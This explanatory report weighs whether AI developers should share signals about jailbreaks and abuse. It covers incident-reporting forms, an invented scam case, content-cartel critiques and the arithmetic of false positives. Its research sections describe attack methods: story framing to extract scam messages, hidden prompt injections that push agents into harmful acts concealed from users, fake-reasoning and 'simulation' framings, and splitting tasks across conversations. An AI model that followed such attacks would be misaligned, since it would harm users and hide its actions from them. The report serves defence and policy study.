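Many jailbreaks come from researchers who don't work for a developer. They usually attack the model themselves, so they can report what they did without exposing anyone else's conversations. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines where such reports go by comparing 12 reporting systems, including those run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and government and security organisations, as well as public databases of AI incidents. It also draws on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including the Frontier Model Forum.

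They found "little evidence" that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Eight of the 12 systems involve some coordination with other organisations, but a researcher who wants every affected developer to know about a flaw usually has to tell each one separately. One developer's form has 7 fields and another's has 53. Most ask only for the model's name, though developers also need to know the version and whether the researcher used the website or the API. If the researcher stops after the first form, the other developers are not told about the flaw.

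This finding is consistent with the Forum's account, because the Forum's members exchange jailbreaks confidentially and a survey of reporting forms might not detect those exchanges. But a researcher who reports a flaw to one member cannot count on the others hearing about it.

Longpre and colleagues built a common form, also called FLARE-AI, to reduce the work. It proceeds as follows:

1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the researcher to the proper authorities and goes no further, because even holding the evidence may be illegal.
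2. The form asks only the questions that fit the earlier answers. Six fields are compulsory, and a thorough report can fill up to 30.
3. Software turns the answers into a file in a standard format that other companies' computers can read and sort.
4. The researcher chooses who receives the file. The form suggests developers, security agencies and databases according to which models the flaw affects, and sends the report to all those selected at once.

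FLARE-AI accepts any kind of flaw, so a trick for getting help with a scam from an AI model would qualify. By default, it keeps no central store of reports, since a collection of unfixed flaws would be worth stealing. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports through it. Longpre and colleagues tried prototypes with security researchers, who filed reports on real flaws they had found earlier. The team has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

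Even if it does, outside researchers mostly discover what a model could be made to do, while developers can see what criminals actually do with it. A form for researchers won't collect what developers know unless developers start filing reports about their own services.

### What the scam group's other suppliers could do

In the invented scam case, suppose C told A and B only about the trick of asking for payment requests as dialogue for a short story. The Forum's agreement would not cover this warning because it concerns fraud, but a broader agreement could.

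B, which translates the group's messages, could generate several hundred artificial payment requests in different languages and train its classifier on them. It could also count how often one account translates nearly identical requests for money to different people, and tell its reviewers not to be reassured by the words "short story". These defences could catch other scam groups that C has never seen, which a list of C's banned accounts could not do. If the scammers switched to asking for film scripts, the count would still work, but the other defences would weaken.

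B would still have trouble finding this group. Suppose its count flags 2,000 accounts in a week and 30 of them belong to the scammers. The others belong to charities, landlords and small firms chasing unpaid invoices. B's reviewers would have to read messages from all 2,000 accounts, including those of 1,970 innocent customers, to find the 30. If C had shared the email addresses that the scammers reused, B could have gone straight to the right accounts. Sharing only techniques keeps customers' details from passing between companies, but it can lead each company to read more of its own customers' conversations.

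A would gain the least, because the group uses A only to invent characters. C could also tell A that the payment requests follow long courtships by such characters, and A could watch for accounts that ask for many characters. But honest writers do this too, so A would still need information linking its customers to C's, such as a payment card or an email address.

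## The case against a common database

Opponents of a common database can agree that the scammers' email addresses would help A and B find them. But they object that A and B would receive C's mistakes just as quickly, that nobody outside the companies could check the entries, and that companies and governments would keep finding new uses for the list. Most of these arguments come from people who watched social networks build shared lists of banned material, and several are stronger for chatbots.

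### Content cartels

In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek calls it a "content cartel" when platforms jointly remove content or people without adequate oversight. Unlike members of ordinary cartels, the platforms advertise their cooperation, and the public often demands it.

If one platform wrongly classifies an image as terrorist material, the other members of a shared database become much more likely to remove it too. Such mistakes happen even when the banned material is clearly defined. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that lists child-abuse images so that companies can block them, added the cover of a Scorpions album to its list. Internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most British web users could not edit Wikipedia at all.

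A shared list also makes it hard to find out who made a decision. When Douek wrote, only GIFCT's members knew what its database of terrorist material held and which of them had added each item. Emma Llansó, then director of free expression at the Center for Democracy & Technology, pointed out in *Platforms Want Centralized Censorship* (2019) that outsiders therefore had no way to notice a wrong entry or get it corrected. She also thought that central control threatened the internet's variety of platforms, which lets a person removed from one platform speak on another.

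Companies have little reason to open their lists voluntarily. In 2019 Facebook, Google and Twitter removed accounts they linked to a Chinese campaign against protesters in Hong Kong. Only Twitter published its data, and researchers soon found innocent accounts among those it had removed. As Douek notes, Twitter took most of the criticism, while the companies that published less escaped it.

Shared lists also tend to widen in scope. Platforms began by fingerprinting child-abuse images, using technology from 2009. In 2016, social media executives hesitated to do the same for terrorist material because people disagree about what counts as terrorism. One predicted that governments "would all come knocking". Under threat of European legislation, the companies announced a database by the end of that year. By 2020, people were proposing similar arrangements for deepfakes, influence campaigns and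 hate speech. In *Extremist Speech Compelled Conformity and Censorship Creep*, Citron (2018) had already named this tendency and warned that a shared blacklist could spread censorship worldwide, whereas a local court can only order a block within its own jurisdiction.

AI developers could follow the same path. The forum CNAS proposes would deal only with distillation, but once its members had a system for matching prompts, they could add fraud with little extra work, and later talk of violence or protest. The worry is that the members would make these choices themselves, probably in a hurry after some terrible event. The history doesn't prove that each extension would be wrong, and someone who thinks fraud victims deserve as much protection as AI companies would welcome the addition of fraud.

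Douek accepts cooperation, with independent oversight, on material that is illegal, fairly easy to define and too difficult for every company to detect alone. For legal but disputed speech, she wants each platform to make its own decision and explain it publicly. She also gives an example of how sharing can protect speech. JustPaste.it, a website run by one man in Poland, had become popular with people spreading ISIS propaganda. He struggled to moderate Arabic and could have removed all of it, but joining GIFCT gave him a way to find the propaganda without doing that. A small AI developer could face a similar choice about chemistry questions in a language that none of its staff can read.

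### Why conversations are a harder case

A terrorist video does harm when people watch it, so a platform can prevent harm by removing it, whatever the uploader intended. A chatbot conversation has no audience, and although some answers are dangerous in themselves, such as working instructions for a weapon, an angry or morbid message usually hurts nobody. The developer has to guess what the message's writer will do next, so a database of flagged conversations would largely be a list of suspicions about people.

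People also write things to chatbots that they would never post publicly. They describe symptoms they have not mentioned to their families, plan murders for novels, ask how extremists recruit for research they are doing, and rage about former employers. In September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office. After her arrest she said that she used AI like a "diary", according to the sheriff, who is quoted in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). A suspect's explanation is weak evidence of how people in general use chatbots. But a threat in a diary can be a plan or just a way of coping with distress, and a reviewer at another company would be even less able to tell which.

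Nobody else can check the decision, either. The Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of human rights abuses, could see that YouTube had deleted over 100,000 of its videos and could protest. When a developer flags a private conversation, no journalist or researcher will notice. Only the user can complain, if someone tells them what happened.

If developers used a shared list to block prompts, they would also be acting before anyone had judged each request. Lawyers use the term prior restraint for censorship that happens before publication, and Vargas Penagos (2025), in *The digital prior restraint*, applies it to filters that screen uploads. Llansó (2020), in *No amount of "AI" in content moderation will solve filtering's prior-restraint problem*, argues that better software would not solve the problem. The term fits chatbots only loosely, since their users aren't publishing anything and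 developers already block some requests before the model answers. Still, a novelist whose prompt was blocked because it matched another company's entry would have to argue with a developer that had not written the entry and might not know why it was there.

Users might also confide less in chatbots if they knew that one developer could share a flag about them with others. That could keep some people from asking for help with violent or suicidal thoughts, though no one knows how many.

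### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10 are dangerous. Its detector catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It therefore flags 9 dangerous users and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the users it flags are dangerous.

The developer now sends its flags to a second company with the same users. If the second company copies them, it acts against the same 9 dangerous people and the same 1,000 harmless ones. Sharing the flags doesn't make them more accurate, and each harmless person loses two accounts instead of one.

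The result is very different if the second company examines its own evidence. Suppose its detector is equally good and its mistakes are unrelated to the first company's. It would also flag about 8 of the 9 dangerous people (90%) and 1 of the 1,000 harmless ones (0.1%). Almost nine in ten of the people flagged by both companies would then be dangerous.

| What the companies do | Dangerous people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
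|---|---|---|---|
| One developer uses its own detector | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| A second developer copies the flags | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| The second developer checks with an independent detector | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| The second developer checks, but repeats half of the first one's mistakes | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Ten developers pool their flags, and each acts on all of them | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

These figures are illustrative and rest on the strong assumption that the detectors' errors are independent. A crime writer may discuss the same murder with two chatbots, and both detectors may wrongly flag the conversation. Developers may also train their detectors on similar examples. If the second detector repeats even half of the first one's mistakes, 500 harmless people remain on the list and the check has achieved little.

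The second company may also have no useful evidence. In the invented scam case, A has only character sketches, so if it checked C's warning against its own records alone, it would probably clear the scammers. Requiring every company to find its own proof protects innocent people, but it gives up much of the benefit that supporters of sharing want.

The last row of the table assumes that all million people use all ten chatbots and that the ten detectors make unrelated mistakes. Each detector wrongly flags a different 1,000 or so people, so the pooled list includes nearly 10,000 innocent people. Independent detectors help if companies wait for several of them to agree, but they lead to more wrongful bans if one flag is enough for a ban.

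Real detectors could have a false-positive rate above 0.1%. Alfano and colleagues allowed theirs to flag up to 5% of harmless sessions. But human reviewers would clear many people before a developer shared anything, and organised campaigns leave far better evidence than individuals do, such as shared payment cards and repeated prompts. If a detector wrongly flagged only one harmless user in a million, it would flag 9 dangerous people and 1 harmless one without any help. So the arithmetic is a much better argument against sharing lists of worrying individuals than against sharing evidence about distillers or scam groups.

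### BSR's assessment of Lantern

In 2023 the Tech Coalition, the industry group behind the child-safety programme Lantern, paid the responsible-business consultancy BSR to examine these risks. BSR did the work between April and August, when ten companies were taking part in Lantern. The resulting *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* supports the programme's aim of protecting children but warns that sharing may harm privacy, free expression and equal treatment. Because Lantern was so new, BSR was mostly predicting harms rather than measuring them.

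BSR was particularly concerned about "unsubstantiated signals", which a company sends after mistakenly identifying a user or some content as harmful. A company can make this mistake without sharing signals, but sharing makes it more likely that someone will act on it, because the signal loses its context. In BSR's example, a company flags every text exchange that contains a certain keyword, and recipients who cannot see the original conversations interpret the flags differently. If several companies act, the user may wrongly lose access to all their services. BSR expected more such errors with grooming and sextortion than with child-abuse images, which are more clearly defined. Most harmful chatbot conversations are closer to grooming in how clearly they can be defined.

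BSR also foresaw that governments could gain access to the database through its members, even if the Tech Coalition had no dealings with governments. An authority that could legally demand one company's records might obtain signals from several others.

BSR made 19 recommendations. Several would suit a database of chatbot signals:

- An expert reads any high-risk signal, such as one that identifies a person, before a member uploads it, and tags it as reviewed.
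- The member fills in a checklist on whether sharing the signal is necessary and proportionate, and uploads a copy with it.
- The database keeps personal data only for a limited time and prevents members from downloading signals in bulk.
- The organisers vet new members and give smaller ones extra help.
- Every member has a procedure for government requests and publishes an annual report on them.

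### Whether the second company would judge afresh

Supporters of sharing can answer most of these objections by proposing that companies treat a signal as a lead, never as grounds for an automatic ban. Lantern already expects members to review a signal by hand and find a breach of their own rules before they act. If the system also had tags showing how strong the evidence is, a working appeal process and prompt deletion, the second company's check would be closer to the third row of the table than to the second.

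Much then depends on whether the second company makes its own decision. BSR warned that some members might act on other companies' decisions without enough checking. It also thought that smaller companies might be unable to review every signal by hand. Llansó expected the same of small platforms that use GIFCT's database. Large platforms can struggle too. After the Christchurch mosque shootings in March 2019, copies of the killer's video reached YouTube at a rate of one per second, and YouTube bypassed its human reviewers to remove them.

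Companies can also follow one another without any database. When Apple removed the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones's material from iTunes, other platforms quickly did the same, and Mark Zuckerberg decided to ban him from Facebook after hearing the news. Douek doubts that they all reached the same conclusion independently at the same time. This was a famous case under intense public pressure, so it may be weak evidence of how a reviewer treats an unknown user.

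Lantern offers a rough check. Its members shared nearly a million signals in 2025 and took about 77,000 actions against accounts, content and web addresses. Members evidently don't act on every signal they receive. But many signals probably concern people who have no account with the recipient, so the totals don't show how often a company finds the person and decides not to act.

A warning from another developer gives a company a reason to ban a user even if it reads his conversations and finds nothing concerning. Banning him loses the company one subscription, but if it keeps him and he later kills someone, lawyers and reporters will ask why it ignored the warning. A reviewer who knows this may read an ambiguous joke as a threat.

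A developer could easily test whether another company's warning influences its reviewers. It could give two groups of reviewers the same conversations, tell only one group that another company had flagged the users, and compare how many users each group banned. If the warning greatly increased bans, the developer could have reviewers make a first judgement before seeing it.

Appeals and deletion help only if corrections reach every company that received the original signal. Douek wants a successful challenge on one platform to count across the whole network, so that people don't have to win the same appeal repeatedly. There could be many corrections to share, given that Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in half a year, though nobody proposes sharing every ban. Deleting an entry from the database would not reopen an account that another company had already closed, so each company would need to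 record which signals it had relied on.

### Better detection and public reports

Opponents of a common database can point to other ways to reduce harm, starting with better detection at each company. If the developer in the example cut its false positives by 90%, it would flag 9 dangerous people and 100 harmless ones. About 8% of its flags would be correct, up from 0.9%, without anyone's data leaving the company. FAR.AI's tests suggest that some developers could also make their safeguards much harder to evade. But A would still see only character sketches, however good its detector became.

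Developers can also publish what they learn. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 follows others in March, August and November 2025. Everyone can read such reports, including small developers that no forum has admitted, and outsiders can question the company's conclusions. But the reports come out too slowly for campaigns that change within a day. The September report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted as early as December 2025. Anthropic had shared intelligence on some cases privately with the authorities and other companies, so even a developer that publishes a lot does not rely on publication alone.

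### Calling the police

When one person seems about to hurt someone, referring the case to the police is the more natural alternative. Two referrals by Anthropic in August and September 2026 drew particular attention.

On a Friday afternoon in August, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). The man told the San Francisco Standard that he had been joking, and as of 4 September the police had not arrested him. Anthropic cited internal policy in refusing to show them his actual messages, according to The American Prospect.

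The Florida woman wrote her first threat early on 26 September and said the next night that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its reviewers read them and the company alerted the authorities. By 30 September she faced a felony charge that carries up to 15 years in prison, according to Dellinger (2026) in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*.

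Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share personal data if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. A support document describes a narrower exception, for emergencies that may lead to imminent physical harm or death. Brinsa found no published account of how serious or credible a threat must be, who decides, how quickly they must act, or what happens to conversations that reviewers read but do not refer. OpenAI's standard of an imminent and credible risk is clearer, but reviewers still have to decide what is credible.

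Anthropic appears to report some threats to the police that its own staff doubt. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) summarises police records that the Standard obtained. Anthropic reported threats against its staff or offices at least nine times in 2026. Five of those reports concerned threats made in chats with Claude or customer support, and in all five Anthropic gave the police details that identified the user. One user had threatened to bomb its headquarters on the afternoon of 29 July. Anthropic went to the police the next day, although the analyst who spoke to them did not consider the threat credible because no attack had happened. It is hard to call this an emergency, though a company may have other good reasons to report threats against itself.

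In another of the five cases, a man in Oklahoma who was angry about a refund wrote that he would come to Anthropic's office with his pistol. The company's security employee found a history of violence and believed the threat, but the man says he kept his account and still uses Claude. If Anthropic had put him in a common database whose members banned people automatically, the other companies could have banned him even though Anthropic, the company he threatened, had not.

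Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process". Other developers may keep similar records. A common database could combine these private lists before the public knows how people get on or off them.

Police can make frightening mistakes too. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) reports that South Korean officers found nothing dangerous when they visited a man whose messages and data Anthropic had sent to the FBI. But a suspect has protections that a banned user lacks. The Florida woman knows the accusation against her, and the court appointed her a lawyer. If a lone person may be violent, referring them to the police is therefore better than warning rival companies, provided the developer sets a clear threshold for referral and keeps to it.

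Reporting to the police is a poor substitute for sharing signals about the romance scammers. Their victims may live in a dozen countries, and the police where the group works may take months to act, if they act at all. In the meantime, developers A and B would go on serving the group.

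## Whether a pattern found by one developer helps another

The risks of sharing are worth taking only if a signal from C would help A and B. No published study has followed a real campaign across two developers' services, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers have measured how often an attack on one model works on another, how much a classifier can learn from a few examples, and how much harm a company misses when it judges each conversation separately. Field evidence also comes from the security industry, where companies have long bought and swapped lists of hostile addresses and files.

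### Whether the same attack works on other models

In 2023, jailbreaks researchers developed on two open models worked on GPT-3.5 over 85% of the time and on Claude 1 and GPT-4 over 45% of the time, according to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026). Newer models resist such attacks better, though not equally well. In *JailBound* (2026), about a fifth of the attacks developed on one of Alibaba's open models worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and over a third worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models refused outright most attacks developed on an open model, while OpenAI's and Google's refused very few. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), attacks that use images hardly carried over, with GPT-5 failing on 26% of harmful requests with the attack image and 24% without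 it.

These studies all started from an open model, because anyone can experiment on one freely. A developer that shares a jailbreak has usually found it on its own model, which is better defended. Attacks found on such models seem to transfer to other models much better.

The best evidence for this comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 contestants hid instructions in emails, code and web pages that an AI agent would read, hoping to make the agent do something harmful and conceal it from its user. Of about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 succeeded. The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

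| Model on which the attack first worked | How often it worked elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest to attack | 44–81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69%, depending on the model |
| Qwen3 VL, one of the easiest | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Warnings from the best-defended developer would help the others the most, but that developer would learn the least from theirs. It therefore has little selfish reason to share, though it may still want to for the sake of public safety.

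The competition's organisers didn't take advantage of this pattern when they shared the attacks. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave the full set only to the British and American government institutes that test AI. A rival of Anthropic would not have received the 44 attacks that beat Opus, although these were the most likely to work on the rival's model.

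The figures probably overstate how well attacks transfer without changes, because contestants could see an approach succeed on one model and adapt it for another. The sample of 44 attacks is also small, and many attacks failed when the organisers repeated them on the model where they had first worked. The attacks hid instructions from a user, which is not quite the same as a user persuading a chatbot to misbehave. But an earlier competition, reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), also found that attacks on stronger models worked widely on weaker ones. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, so a developer can learn something about its next model from attacks on its last one.

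Old attacks do become less effective as models improve. The rerun attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The organisers have since repeated the competition several times, partly because a fixed set of attacks goes out of date quickly. The most recent round was in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

*APort Vault* (2026) gives a less favourable result for sharing. Its researchers ran 2,809 attacks on 14 models, trying to make AI agents send unauthorised payments. Only 83 attacks beat any model. Of those, 43 beat exactly one, and none beat more than five. A company that switched models to escape a known attack would probably have succeeded, but would have gained no general protection. The researchers limit this conclusion to the payment system they tested, and note that requesting a payment carried over between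 models far more readily than completing one.

One way to reconcile the two results is to distinguish an attack's wording from the idea behind it. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contestants' attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy overall, which involves planting fake reasoning, was also among the best against each of three groups: OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and open models. The exact text often stops working on another model, but an attacker who knows the idea can rewrite it. A developer that receives only the text might test it, see it fail and wrongly conclude that its own model is safe.

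Some attacks were exceptions and worked across models and scenarios with almost the same wording. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, which presented the situation to the model as a simulation, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. A fingerprint that tolerates small changes could have linked these attacks.

### What a developer can learn from a few examples

A developer that hears about a jailbreak has to stop its variations too, since attackers will change the wording as soon as the original fails. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how many examples this takes. They used six known ways of jailbreaking models and proceeded as follows:

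1. They gave the defence one successful example of each technique.
2. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variations on each example, asking for different harmful things in the same style.
3. They retrained a classifier on these variations, together with harmless prompts.
4. They attacked again, with the same techniques and with altered versions that the classifier had never seen.

The attacks' success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for the original techniques and more than 15 for the altered ones. The classifier blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. The generated variations accounted for much of this drop in attack success. Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate was about 12% without them and 1.3% with them.

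Peng and colleagues warn that a rapid response may come too late if a single answer can do serious damage, though it could still protect other developers if the first developer warned them.

Their experiment used models from 2024 in a laboratory, but a similar method now runs in a commercial product. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a classifier for screening other companies' chatbots. When Sangfor's staff confirm a new threat, they write a description and supply at least 30 examples. AI agents turn these into about 4,000 harmful and harmless training samples, check them and retrain the classifier. The process takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand.

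Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in a language that the models that wrote its training samples were weak in. It also handles only single requests and answers, so it would miss attacks that build up over a conversation. Clymer and colleagues assume in their example safety case that a developer could update its defences every 24 hours. Despite the system's limits, Sangfor's results make this more plausible, at least for a small classifier.

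One developer could also easily send another a description with 30 examples. If six developers had each seen five examples of a new technique, none would have enough for Sangfor's method, but together they would.

A developer could try to find new attacks without outside help by looking for unusual prompts. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that does this and then trains itself on what it finds. The researchers had found that one of Meta's fixed classifiers caught 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts, but only 12% after they encoded the prompts. Their own classifier usually reached its best performance against a new attack after two rounds of updating.

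But when Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on their new threats, it never adapted to two of them. Both were kinds of misinformation, and the requests were worded normally. Fraud often looks normal too, so A and B are unlikely to find C's scammers by searching for strange prompts. A tip about ordinary-looking activity may be more useful to them than another example of a strange-looking jailbreak.

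Developers could also share finished defences instead of examples, but this looks less promising. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) studied 82 models from 24 providers. Their defence put a sample attack and a refusal before each user's prompt. They chose the sample that best protected one model, then tried it on others. It worked better when the two models tended to answer questions alike, and this similarity predicted how well the defence would transfer better than whether the models came from the same company.

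With the defence that suited them best, the models answered only 41% of harmless requests, down from 73%. On attacks that the researchers had held back, harmful answers fell by roughly as much as harmless ones. Other defences may transfer better, but a developer would probably do best to build its own defence from another company's examples.

### How quickly a detector goes out of date

Even a good detector needs new examples, because people keep inventing jailbreaks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how fast this happens, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from a public website where users voted for the ones that worked. Piet and colleagues used the votes to estimate which jailbreaks people would have tried each day, and paired each jailbreak with a harmful request.

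A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then retrained a detector every week on its own judgements of the past week's prompts. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the detector that was never retrained. Retraining on human labels for every new prompt did no better than retraining on the detector's own judgements.

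This weakens the case for sharing. If jailbreaks change gradually, a large developer can keep up by learning from its own traffic, and another company's examples may add little. The experiment used jailbreaks that anyone could have copied from the internet in 2023, so it can't show how quickly people change the ones they keep secret.

Retraining worked less well for a detector that started with little data. With only one week of labelled prompts, the self-trained detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% when people labelled the new prompts. Both figures are for a setting that wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts. A new or small developer could therefore gain a lot from labelled examples that a larger one already has.

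The retrained detector also failed against sudden changes. When Piet and colleagues tried two automated methods of attack that were absent from the data, it caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers. A second tool caught 51% and 79%. It separates the jailbreak from the user's harmful request, combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and checks how many kinds of harmful answer come back. If the model answers many of these requests, the jailbreak works in general.

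This tool was built for detection, but separating the reusable part of a jailbreak from the request it accompanies could also help developers share safely. A developer could send only the reusable part, which rarely contains personal details, and others could test it with their own requests. The tool separated the two correctly 95% of the time, so a person would still have to check the result before the developer shared it.

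### When harm shows only across several conversations

A user can pursue a harmful project without a jailbreak by dividing the work into innocent-looking pieces and asking for each in a new conversation. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested this on nine models with two tasks, one involving phishing and the other an incendiary weapon. They counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of what the task required. On average, attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time with everything in one prompt, 26% with the requests spread over one conversation, and 37.4% with separate conversations. The pattern didn't hold for every model.

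Their detector, Magnet, tries to identify attacks that are split across conversations. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs. After each conversation, a language model reads what the chatbot produced and marks each component as present or absent. Magnet then adds any new component to a permanent record for that user. Suppose an attack needs three components, and a user obtains the first in one conversation and the second in two others. The three conversations are marked 100, 010 and 010, so the combined record is 110, or two of the three components. Repeated requests and harmless conversations don't change the record. Magnet flags the user once the record contains a large enough share of the components.

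Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on 336 scenarios, which combined their own attacks with real ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts. They compared it with one detector that judges each conversation separately and another that keeps only the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history.

| Detector | Share of attacks it caught | Share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
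| The 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | About 95% (implied by its other scores) |

The big improvement comes from looking at conversations together, and Magnet does this only slightly better than the simpler detector. Its advantage is clearer when an attacker floods the history with copies of one suspicious message. With 25 copies, Magnet still caught 66% of attacks, while the simpler detector caught 43%.

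Isak and Dressman do not report a false-positive rate, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet caught 126 of the 168 attacks and wrongly flagged about 6 of the 168 harmless scenarios, or nearly 4%. At that rate, a developer with a million harmless users would flag over 35,000 of them. Ordinary users might trigger fewer false alarms, since some of the harmless scenarios were failed attacks. The rate would still have to be much lower before anyone could safely share the names of flagged users.

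Magnet links conversations by user ID, and the researchers assumed that an attacker uses only one, so the test did not cover attacks spread across several accounts or companies. They suggest payment methods, devices and internet addresses as better ways to link conversations in future work. They also say that an attacker who sent each piece to the model least likely to refuse it would probably do even better.

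In the invented scam case, suppose the experts' list has three components: a false persona, a translated courtship and a request for money. A, B and C would each record only one, so a detector that requires two would flag nobody. Their combined records would include all three. The companies could share the experts' list without revealing anything about their users, but to combine their records they would need account signals or another way to match users.

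### What cyber-threat feeds have in common

The closest comparison is with threat feeds, the lists of hostile internet addresses, web domains and files that security companies sell and volunteers publish. Buyers expect a list of known threats to help them block future attacks. In *Reading the Tea leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) call this expectation reasonable and compare a range of feeds to see whether they meet it.

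A later study, *A different cup of TI?* (2020), compared two commercial feeds and four free ones. The feeds rarely contained the same information, according to Dark Reading's *Research Casts Doubt on Value of Threat Intel Feeds*. When an entry did appear in both commercial feeds, the second vendor listed it an average of one month after the first.

The low overlap can mean that adding a second feed helps a lot or that it helps very little. Suppose two feeds each list 100 hostile addresses and have only 5 in common. If all 195 addresses threaten everyone, a company that has one feed will nearly double its coverage by adding the other. But if each vendor mostly lists the attackers that target its own customers, the 95 new addresses may never contact the company, and checking them will waste its time.

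Even on the hopeful reading, the two feeds combined would miss most threats. If both were random samples of the same threats, an overlap of 5% would imply about 2,000 threats in total, and the feeds together would cover less than 10% of them.

The delay is just as hard to interpret. The first vendor could have given the second a month's warning, but it would have helped only if the attackers were still using the same address. Some attackers change tactics in much less than a month, as MiniMax did.

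To find out which reading is right, a company would have to check another company's entries against its own traffic and count how many lead to a real attack. Little research of this kind exists. In *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Jin, Kim and colleagues studied the volume, timeliness, coverage and quality of about 6 million shared records, and noted how few studies had examined whether such data reduces attacks. Similarly, the published totals for Lantern don't show how effective sharing is for child safety.

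AI developers may have more users in common than security vendors have customers, because the same people can open accounts with every major chatbot. Some of the groups that OpenAI and Anthropic caught had done so.

The 2020 study also included interviews with 14 security professionals who used paid feeds. They cared less about coverage than about saving their analysts' time. Developers' reviewers are probably just as busy, so they might get more from ten signals with an explanation of what happened and how serious it was than from 10,000 unexplained fingerprints.

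### Testing signals on real traffic

For now, the evidence best supports sharing techniques, each as a short description with a few dozen varied examples. Developers should share the examples quickly, and the examples should preferably come from those whose models are hardest to attack. The evidence for sharing fingerprints of exact text is much weaker, except against campaigns that repeat one template. Magnet's results suggest that linking accounts would reveal harm that developers would miss by sharing techniques alone, but only if the links are accurate. None of these experiments tested behaviour signals, so the evidence for those comes mostly from distillation campaigns.

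The missing experiment would trace the same campaign through two developers' real traffic. It could be done after the fact, without banning anyone new. Suppose C has already closed the scammers' accounts and B still has its own records from the same months. B could form four teams of reviewers and give each team one kind of signal from C: the technique, a fingerprint, the pattern of activity or the email addresses. Each team would search B's records independently. B would then count how many of the group's accounts each team found, how many innocent customers' conversations it read and how much sooner B could have acted.

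The developers would have to repeat this with several campaigns, including some that C found hard to detect, because those that companies publish may be unusually easy to trace. The government institutes that already receive the competition's attacks on several developers' models could check the results. If the team that knew only the technique found most of the scammers, B would have little reason to ask C for their email addresses.

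## How conversations could be matched without being disclosed

Even if B needs the scammers' email addresses, C may not have to share them in readable form. Two companies can each encode their records, compare the encoded versions and learn only which records they have in common. The same method could work for prompts, but it would miss those that people have reworded. An encoding that still matches reworded prompts has to preserve some information about the text, and an outsider may be able to recover that information.

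### Exact hashes

An ordinary hash is the simplest way to disguise a message. C could hash the scammers' payment message and send the hash to B, which would hash the messages on its own service and look for a match. Comparing hashes takes very little computation, even with millions of entries. Different texts almost never have the same hash, so a match is strong evidence that the same words appeared on both services.

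But the scammers put a new name in each message, so the hashes would differ. The companies could remove names, capital letters and punctuation before hashing, but if a scammer also changed "hospital" to "clinic", the hashes would still differ.

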